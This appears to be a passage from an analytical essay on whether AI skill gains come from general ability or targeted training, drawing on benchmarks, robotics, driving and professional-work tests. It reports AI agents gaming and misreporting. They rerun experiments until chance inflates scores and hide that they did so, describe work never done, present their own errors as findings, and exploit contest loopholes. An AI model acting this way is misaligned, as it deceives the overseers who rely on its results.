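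Computer use was about two years behind mathematics and programming but improved at about the same rate. General ability would explain the similar rates, and either weaker training or greater difficulty could explain why computer use was behind. Clumsy tools are a more mundane cause. In an analysis by one computer-use benchmark's creators, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined. Driving is weak evidence about whether skills transfer, because Tesla trains a separate system for it.

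Equal doubling times may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length makes almost no difference to how hard it is for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI's time horizon on computer use was a few minutes or less in 2025. If length and difficulty are related in the same way for computer-use tasks, part of that horizon's fast growth came from the easier gains between 2 and 30 minutes.

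The choice of benchmarks also favours the general view. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning. The skills that are cheap to train all improved quickly, which the pressure theory also predicts. The benchmarks almost entirely left out management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

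Estimates of individual models' time horizons are imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the progress of 2025 was measured on only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, far too little to explain a fortyfold gap between fields.

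METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier ones, since going from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to 40 hours takes just over four doublings, or about 15 months at that pace.

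Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evidently, years of heavy training on code and mathematics had not carried over well enough for models to match people on these tasks. But the results could still fit the view that AI ability is general if designing a good test is simply harder than most programming, and two tasks are too few to rule that out.

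### Does one factor explain benchmark scores?

If general ability exists, a model that does well on one benchmark should do well on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) builds on this idea by placing models and benchmarks on one scale, much as a chess website rates both puzzles and players. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about halfway between the lowest and highest possible results.

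Epoch AI uses this method to combine 39 benchmarks into a single number per model, and that number predicts the separate scores well. It also compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Epoch AI's overview gives 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

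Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This common factor captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. After it was removed, a second, much weaker factor remained, which was associated with good results on agent tasks and poor results on vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second factor were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

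Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such data. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Suppose a company trains each new model separately on mathematics and on law, and each scores ten points higher on both than the one before. The two scores would correlate perfectly even if nothing learned in mathematics helped with law.

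The wide range of release dates is a serious problem for the benchmark comparison. The models date from 2019 to 2025, and a 2025 model beats a 2019 one at almost anything, so general progress over those years could create the correlation. A fairer comparison would use models released within a few months of each other with similar amounts of computing power.

The "Claudiness" factor is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. However, the factor was barely distinguishable from chance.

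Researchers don't agree on the number of factors either. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023: one found a single general factor, and the other found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). The number depends partly on which models and tests are included. Even a single well-supported factor would have no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues this by comparison with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. A common factor can therefore help rank models, but it can't show that general ability grew twice as much in one year as in another.

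### General-purpose models that design proteins

Protein design is a recent candidate for transfer. Scientists normally use specialised models such as RFdiffusion to design new proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design protein shapes and sequences with reasoning and ordinary code. For one target, a GPT-6 model proposed how the new protein and the target might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and building blocks that would support that fit.

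The protein company Onava made the designs and tested them. The main results are in two news reports, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) and oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

| Task | General-purpose model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that bind to a target, in the laboratory | 35 of 322 (10.9%), GPT-6.2 | 19%, RFdiffusion in its original paper |
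| New binding loops for antibody fragments, in the laboratory | 128 of 182 (70%) | – |
| Proteins built around a fixed part, on a computer | 43.7%, an unreleased OpenAI model | 27.8%, RFdiffusion |
| Fitting small molecules to proteins, on a computer | 93%, GPT-6.2 | 50%, DiffDock-L |

GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of the small binding proteins, but specialised models supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test. The 35 hits were spread unevenly, with 18 on one target and only one on another. The 10.9% and 19% come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable. When building proteins around a fixed part, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, and only the unreleased model beat RFdiffusion.

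The GPT-6 models learned mostly from text and code, yet they can compete with specialised software at designing molecules. That would be strong evidence of transfer if they had practised little protein work. "Intrinsic" here means only that the model did not call on a biology model while designing, so OpenAI may still have trained it on proteins. The company has an obvious interest in the field and had already released GPT-Rosalind, a model tuned for biology research. oaoage adds that memorised material may have affected some of the computer benchmarks. Without knowing how much protein work the GPT-6 models practised, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the skill came from other training.

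Even within biology, the GPT-6 models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, although that task seems closely related to protein design. All these comparisons are with other software, so they don't show whether AI has surpassed human protein designers.

Comparing GPT-Rosalind, a model tuned for biology, with the general-purpose GPT-5.4 gives an idea of what targeted training adds. Heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports that GPT-Rosalind did better on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, which tests skills such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. This suggests that general ability also matters on these tasks, since otherwise GPT-Rosalind should have won nearly all of them.

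Transfer from text and pictures to movement has been much weaker. In Physical Intelligence's household tests, the standard model of images and text never succeeded without earlier robot training. Its training data presumably included plenty about keys and greasy pans, but that didn't enable it to control a robot arm well enough to do the tasks.

### General ability plus extra training

The two views can be combined. Let G be a model's general ability, P the extra skill it gains from training aimed at one task, and H the level needed to match people at that task. AI surpasses people when

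G + P > H.

In the following invented example, general ability starts at 0 and rises by one point a year, and the extra training is in place from the start.

| Skill | Level needed (H) | Extra from training (P) | Years until AI matches people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Programming | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Planning research | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Programming becomes superhuman before summarising, although it is harder, because its extra training outweighs the difference in difficulty. The same amount of extra training isn't enough to move research planning ahead of summarising. Summarising becomes superhuman without any direct training. In this account, training pressure changes the order mainly among skills of similar difficulty, and a skill can come late despite heavy training.

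Persuasion is one of the few skills for which researchers have measured the effects of both targeted optimisation and general ability. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, using a reward model to choose persuasive replies helped open models as much as one would expect from about 29 times as much computing power in pretraining. In leading companies' models, the gain was equivalent to only about 2.5 times as much. Targeted optimisation was a much better substitute for general ability in the weaker, open models than in the stronger ones.

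The combined account fits the evidence better than either extreme because it allows for both a broad rise in written work and large differences between fields, such as the delay in computer use. But it is harder to refute, since extra training can explain any surprisingly early skill and difficulty can explain any late one. G and P aren't fully separate. If training on programming teaches a model to plan and check its work, pressure on that one skill also raises G.

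The most direct way to separate the effects of general ability and training pressure is to make several copies of one pretrained model and give each the same amount of reinforcement learning in a different field, such as mathematics, programming or law. Every copy then takes the same tests in every field, along with a copy that had no extra training. If the mathematics copy improves at law nearly as much as the law copy does, general ability explains most of the gain. If each copy improves only in its own field, training pressure explains it. Only a developer could afford to run this experiment at the scale of a leading model.

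Epoch AI suggests an easier test, which is to check whether scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual, and that no model has seen, follow the common factor. But it is hard to know what counts as unusual, because developers don't disclose what they train their models on. If they published the number of graded attempts in each field, researchers could use those totals to predict where a new model should do better or worse than its general ability implies, and then compare the predictions with its scores.

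## Which skills have stayed behind, and does weak training pressure explain them?

AI models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still have trouble reading clocks with hands. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the best model's accuracy at this task as 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. A developer could easily apply training pressure by generating millions of images of clocks with known times and having a program mark the answers, though the gain might not extend to unusual dials. Clock reading has probably stayed behind because few customers need it.

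Other skills lag for less trivial reasons. A model may get too few graded attempts, the grade may not track the skill, or gains in training may not carry over to real tasks. In all these cases useful pressure is missing, and more training should help. Training can also reward the opposite of the skill, in which case more training makes the model worse at it until someone changes the grade.

| Skill | Graded attempts | Accuracy of the grade | Carry-over to real tasks |
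|---|---|---|---|
| Housework by robots | Slow and costly outside simulation | Good | Weak |
| Driving | Plentiful, but serious crashes are rare | Good for ordinary driving, slow for safety | Limited by place and weather |
| Open-ended research | Very few | Poor | Weak |
| Admitting ignorance | Plentiful | Often rewards guessing | Unclear |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | Plentiful, but on other puzzles | Good | Weak |
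| Literary writing | Plentiful for short passages | Poor for literary quality | Unclear |

### Sport and housework

Robots have quickly overtaken people at running. *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that only six of the robots finished the 2025 race in Beijing. A year later a robot beat the human world record for the half-marathon, and in August 2026 other robots beat the human world records at shorter distances.

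| Distance | Fastest robot | Human record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.86 seconds | 9.58 seconds |
| 400 m | 38.15 seconds | 43.03 seconds |
| 1,500 m | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 3 minutes 26 seconds |
| Half-marathon | 50 minutes 26 seconds | 57 minutes 20 seconds |

A Global Times report (2026) gives the winning robot's half-marathon time, and *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the times at 400 and 1,500 metres. At its average half-marathon speed, the robot would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than anyone has run it. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave robots an even chance of beating the best runners at that distance by about 2028, so robots effectively reached that speed two years early.

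These records depend a good deal on strong motors, and cars have been faster than people for over a century. The robot that set the 100-metre record fell after hitting a padded barrier at the finish. Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering quoted in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), thinks the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes. Robots have made some progress on recovering from mistakes. In the 400-metre race, one tripped over a fallen rival, regained its balance within seconds and set the record.

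Table tennis is a better test of skill, because a player has to read the opponent's shot and respond in a fraction of a second. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reports that in April 2025 Ace, a robot built by Sony AI, won three of five matches against elite players but lost both its matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace played eight professionals between February and April 2026 and won at least one match against seven of them. The players it beat included Miyuu Kihara, who ranks 26th in the world among women, and Miu Hirano, who once ranked fifth.

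Only four of the nine sessions had outside umpires. In those, Ace won every match against Kihara and Hirano, half its matches against one man and a third against another. Hirano guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The professionals were unfamiliar with Ace, which may have helped it, though the one player who returned for a second session did worse in it. Ace has therefore surpassed many professionals but probably not the best players.

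Ace learned to rally through reinforcement learning in a simulation, where it could make many attempts and a program could score them. Transferring what it learned to a real table was harder. Many serves that worked in the simulation failed on the table because Sony AI had practised them all with the same simulated toss of the ball. Far fewer failed when it varied the toss. The company also used data from real matches to correct its simulated physics, and it added professionals' shots to the training. After a year of this, Ace went from losing to professionals to usually beating them. The game depends on fast perception and movement, which Moravec expected machines to master last.

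The humanoid robots that played table tennis at the Beijing games in August used ten cameras around the table and had none on board (Global Times, *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning*, 2026). A house has no such cameras, so a robot there has to locate objects with its own sensors.

Housework is much further behind. The *AI Index Report 2026* gives robots a 12% success rate at "real household tasks", but that figure comes from a simulated contest in 2025, whose results appear on Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard*. The winning team, the Robot Learning Collective, fully completed 12.4% of tasks on the final test and scored 26% with partial credit for partly finished tasks. The team found that its model had almost solved some tasks but failed others in all ten trials.

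People can do the tasks with the robot's arms and grippers, so its body is not what holds it back. For the next round of the contest, people controlling the simulated robot recorded 20,000 demonstrations, which took 1,950 hours, according to Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026).

The length of the tasks explains part of the low score. On RLBench, a simulated test of short actions such as stacking objects, the best method succeeds 89.4% of the time. A robot with that success rate on every step would complete a chain of 19 steps only 12% of the time, if mistakes were independent and it never recovered from one. The two tests use different robots and methods, so this calculation only illustrates how a robot that usually succeeds at short actions can still fail at most long kitchen tasks.

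Robots practice slowly outside a simulation. The demonstrations lasted just under six minutes on average. At that rate, one real robot working day and night would need 11 years to make a million attempts, and someone would have to put the dirty dishes back after each one. By contrast, a computer can check a million answers to arithmetic problems in seconds.

The simulated housework contest is hard for the training pressure theory to explain. A program can grade the attempts and nothing breaks, so robots should have had plenty of practice. Scores may have stayed low because a model learns little from long tasks it almost never finishes, or because few laboratories trained heavily on the contest in its first year. If the theory is right, scores in simulated housework should now rise much faster than robots' success in real homes.

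### Driving

Google began its self-driving project, which became Waymo, in 2009. Driving attracted enormous investment, and it seems to offer clear feedback because everyone agrees that a car should stay in its lane and avoid collisions. Yet driverless cars reached mass use only in 2025. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, Waymo was providing about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, and the Chinese service Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides that year.

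Whether these cars have surpassed human drivers depends on the conditions. The *AI Index Report 2026* describes their early safety records as promising, but the cars mostly operate in good weather, and people can take over remotely when one gets stuck. A fair comparison would be with careful human drivers on the same streets, in the same weather, with similar help.

Driving seems to count against the theory if we measure training pressure by investment, but less so if we measure it by how often a car gets feedback on how well it avoids serious crashes. Ordinary driving gives constant feedback, but people already do it well. To surpass them, a car must avoid serious crashes, which are very rare. In the United States there is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before its operator could be 95% confident that its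 death rate was lower than that. If the operator changed the software partway through, it would strictly have to restart the count.

Developers of self-driving cars can use near misses, minor collisions and simulated emergencies as substitutes for serious crashes, which are far rarer. Each is an imperfect measure of driving skill. For example, a car that often brakes unnecessarily has few collisions but drives poorly. Simulation designers are also least likely to have planned for the rarest situations.

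This explanation doesn't rely on hindsight, since anyone could have looked up the crash rate in 2009. But it also depends heavily on how well people already perform. Answering 95% of questions correctly may be enough for a chatbot to beat most people, but a car that handled only 95% of junctions correctly would soon crash. Even with perfect feedback, AI would probably have surpassed people at driving later than at tasks they often fail.

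### Long projects and research judgement

The best-known evidence that people do better on long projects comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven engineering tasks from machine-learning research. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites its finding that the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI when both had 32. The 32 hours were split across several attempts and only the best one counted, so the test compared how much people and AI gained from extra time, not how well they could sustain a 32-hour project.

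Those agents ran on models from 2024. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) puts the time horizon at about 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. By November 2026 it had reached roughly a working week. The longest measurements are uncertain, and METR (2026) did not consider its own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's summer 2026 model, robust. Still, a project's length alone no longer keeps AI behind when the goal is clear.

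AI agents did poorly in one test of open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions. They rejected both, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

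The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions similar to those the human authors had taken. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and gave up on them. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They had AI reviewers check their drafts dozens of times, and the reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research.

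The human authors had worked on the same questions for months, so they had more time than the agents. But the agents finished hours early and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a shortage of time or money is unlikely to explain their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the papers.

There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate about self-improving AI, and they brought in collaborators who disagreed with them. Some of these collaborators doubt that the agents lacked creativity and think the agents got locked into an early view and couldn't use feedback.

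AI does much better in the same field when a program scores the results. Kirgis and colleagues list several such cases, including one in which agents beat a human baseline at making a small language model train faster. Prime Intellect, the AI company behind that experiment, later tested newer models on a similar task without internet access. None invented a fundamentally new method, and the best results combined ideas similar to those already in the literature. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best in a similar contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, and that it was also the best at exploiting loopholes in the rules.

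The contrast within one field is some of the better evidence for the pressure theory, because the same models have the same knowledge of AI research in both cases. But the scored tasks are also narrower, so some of the difference may come from their being easier.

Even people struggle to grade research reliably. Kirgis and colleagues describe an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and repeating the process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. A model trained on such decisions would get a noisy signal, and it would probably learn to write papers that impress a hurried reviewer.

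But a clear score at the end is not enough either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that measured success numerically. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. For comparison, the researchers used a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time.

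On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for the method slowing down training and removed improvements that came from luck. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. The human method is a demanding baseline because it comes from a published success, and nobody knows how many people tried and failed to find something as good. Newer models did better, but the paper was probably in their training data, and they still didn't match the human method. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the published method without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and abandoned it after several poor results.

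Training in this case lacks enough attempts. A developer using the eight-attempt method might want to train a model on 1,000 such problems. At 3,000 processor-hours per attempt, the 8,000 attempts would take 24 million processor-hours, about 17 times as much as all the reinforcement learning in the training process documented in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. Smaller experiments would use less computing time, but their results often don't hold at full size.

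Some of the training pressure also rewards the wrong behaviour. When Sol and Fable 5 stopped making progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Training on checkable rewards could easily teach this habit, because it rewards a lucky score as much as a deserved one.

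A larger test found the same problem in other sciences. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at American national laboratories each supplied an unpublished direction for follow-up research and a list of conditions that a good paper on it must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

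Developers could use the scientists' lists as a kind of marking guide for training. An integrity check that compares a paper with the agent's records would be even more useful, because it would penalise the inflated write-ups that a simple score rewards. Newer models already do better on narrow tests of judgement. In one test that Clark describes, an agent has to measure how a material conducts heat, using a simulator that may have the physics wrong. When the simulator leaves out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cope reliably at their default settings. At the end of November 2026, people at AI companies still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue, according to AISI's *Technical primer*.

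### Knowing when one does not know

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Training for this should be easy, because a developer can ask a model millions of questions with known answers and check whether it responds "I don't know" when it would otherwise be wrong.

Models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this as a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) lists rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59% in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, the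 one with a 59% rate also gives about 24 wrong answers, while the one with a 4% rate gives about two and admits ignorance on the other 38.

A capable model might guess because the usual scoring gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess can only help. Suppose that, under the eight-attempt method, a model says "I don't know" seven times and makes one lucky guess. As with any single success in eight, training then makes the guess much more likely and each honest answer slightly less likely. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research arguing that common training and testing practices do reward confident guessing in this way.

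A penalty for wrong answers reverses the incentive. If a wrong answer costs p points, admitting ignorance costs nothing and the model's chance of being right is c, a guess earns on average

c − (1 − c) × p.

This is above zero only when c is greater than p / (1 + p). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three points the threshold is 75%, and with nine points it is 90%.

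Graded attempts are plentiful here, and the training pressure is strong. If only the number of attempts mattered, models should have become excellent at admitting ignorance. The theory can therefore be right only if it accounts for what the grades reward. The low rates for Google's models suggest that the problem is fixable, though Google could have achieved them in several ways, and a model can also get a low rate by refusing questions it would have answered correctly.

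It isn't clear that AI is worse than people at knowing the limits of its competence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* holds that human experts usually know their limits better than models do, but it relies partly on studies of older models that claimed to be 80 to 100% sure regardless of accuracy. A fair comparison would give people the same questions and the same reward for guessing, since students also guess on multiple-choice exams that don't penalize errors.

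### Unfamiliar puzzles and learning from few examples

Researchers use puzzles to test how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. The best-known series is ARC-AGI, created by the AI researcher François Chollet. In its second edition, people solved the puzzles in 62% of 13,405 attempts and typically took 2.2 minutes. Leading models scored under 5% when that edition came out in 2025, though models have since improved a great deal.

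The third edition, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how efficiently the player acts compared with people, so trying actions at random until something works scores low. People solved all the games, according to the AI news outlet Machine Heart. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

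Part of the gap came from how the test ran the models. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on two settings that its products already use. One lets the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other condenses a long history so that it still fits in the model's memory. Testing with these settings is arguably fairer, since a person playing the game also remembers what they have tried. Even with them on, Sol was far less efficient than people at games that many people would find easy.

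Puzzle games are easy to attempt many times and can be graded exactly, so what's missing must be the carry-over of skill from practised games to new ones. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar games, but the test's designers try to make each game unlike anything the model has practised. If practice on a wide range of games eventually raises scores on truly new ones, the weakness came from a lack of varied training. If scores rise only on games that resemble the practice material, the training-pressure theory leaves out something important about how people learn.

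People also need far less material to learn from than language models do. By age 13, a child has encountered fewer than 100 million words, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, and language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Models also tend to lose old skills when developers train them on new material, and a deployed model doesn't keep learning from its work as an employee does.

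Ordinary training puts almost no pressure on the skill of learning from few examples. It adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions, but developers choose the rule for adjusting them, and that rule stays the same throughout training. Reading more text therefore can't make the model a more efficient learner in the sense that matters here. The pressure to improve the rule falls on researchers, who look for better training methods but have often found it easier to add data and computing power. Evolution, by contrast, shaped the learning rules of animals over hundreds of millions of years. So weak pressure fits the evidence on this skill, but adding more graded attempts would not be the obvious remedy.

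A model can also learn by picking up a pattern from examples within a single conversation, and training does improve this ability. ARC-AGI tests this kind of learning, which would help an agent in a new job, at least until the conversation ended.

### Literary writing

Literary writing has no answer key. Plenty of people rate models' stories, but they usually compare two short passages and choose quickly. Tidy sentences and an uplifting ending may win many of these comparisons, though a reader who found them in every story would soon tire of them. Training on these choices could therefore make models pleasant but predictable writers.

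Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared AI models with graduates of creative writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, and readers judged the passages without knowing who wrote them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writers, while ordinary readers had no consistent preference. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and expert readers came to prefer the AI's passages for both style and quality.

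That is unusually direct evidence that the right training was missing. After a small amount of training aimed at the skill, the same company's model went from clearly worse to somewhat better in experts' judgement. However, the training was imitation and the task was to resemble an existing author, whereas the best writers do something that could not be learned from any earlier author's books.

Whole books are also much harder to grade than passages. A 90,000-word novel takes about six hours to read, so a reader would need more than a working week to compare eight attempts at one novel. An AI judge could read them in minutes, but somebody would first have to show that it can tell good novels from bad ones, and critics often disagree for decades about whether a novel is good.

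## Does the order in real use match the order in tests?

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games using the two settings that had also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A month later, Epoch AI tried Astra on work its own staff do, and the results met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee.

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every result, even with a score of 65%, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the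 models it was testing.

The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needs judgement. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer drew a simple one. The researchers had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the researchers tested newer models in November and again none met the employee standard. In this small sample from one unusual employer, the checkable work came first.

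### Professional work

Larger tests of professional work give very different impressions of how close AI is to replacing people. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 well-paid and mostly digital occupations. Each task involves producing something like a document, a spreadsheet or a presentation. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled results, one from a model and one from a human professional.

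When GDPval came out in 2025, the best model did at least as well as the professional on nearly half of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. In updated results, the top model won or tied about 74% of comparisons. Some newer figures compare models only with one another, so they don't show how a model would do against a person. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* gives the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, a rating of 1866, nine points ahead of the next model. On the usual chess-style scale, that lead means winning about 51% of comparisons between the two.

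The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Its 240 projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

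When the test came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in it. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Cost wasn't the obstacle to completing more, since Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the projects' combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each.

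Both tests count a tie with a professional as a success, so the grading can't explain most of the gap between 74% and 15.8%. The tasks differ more than the grading does. A GDPval task has clear instructions and calls for one piece of office work. A freelance project may require a 3D model, a set of matching images and hours of work in graphical programs. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed.

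An evaluator has to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI judges often don't. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. It then passed far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when human evaluators passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A developer could use such a judge to choose between two models, but training a model against it would reward more attractive pictures of broken designs.

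The freelance results also don't fit well with the idea that AI surpasses people at short tasks first. Success did not fall as projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, both of which a professional can do quickly.

Some evidence suggests that targeted training helps with office work. OpenAI says it gave Astra such training for professional environments, and Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, compared with 18.1% for Sol. On LifeSciBench, which covers the life sciences, the two models scored nearly the same, with 60.3% for Astra and 59.9% for Sol. OpenAI changed much else between the two models, so the training may not account for all of the gain on AutomationBench.

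### Programs that a maintainer would accept

Programming has the best automatic checks of any common office job, but code that passes them can still be rejected. The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes go into it, and they refuse working code that is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. FrontierCode, a test from the AI coding company Cognition, tries to measure whether maintainers would accept a model's change. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026).

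Some criteria are "blockers", meaning a maintainer would reject any change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score for quality. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in the comparison accompanying Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

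That figure is not the share of changes a maintainer would accept. Because failures count as zero,

score = (share of solutions with no blocker) × (average mark of those solutions).

No mark can exceed 100%, so at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's solutions had no blocker. If those solutions averaged 90%, they made up about 55% of the total.

Cognition gives no score for human programmers. In 80% of tasks, the model solution differs from the change the project adopted, and audits often found that the adopted code missed some cases. Human contributors might therefore fall well short of 100% too.

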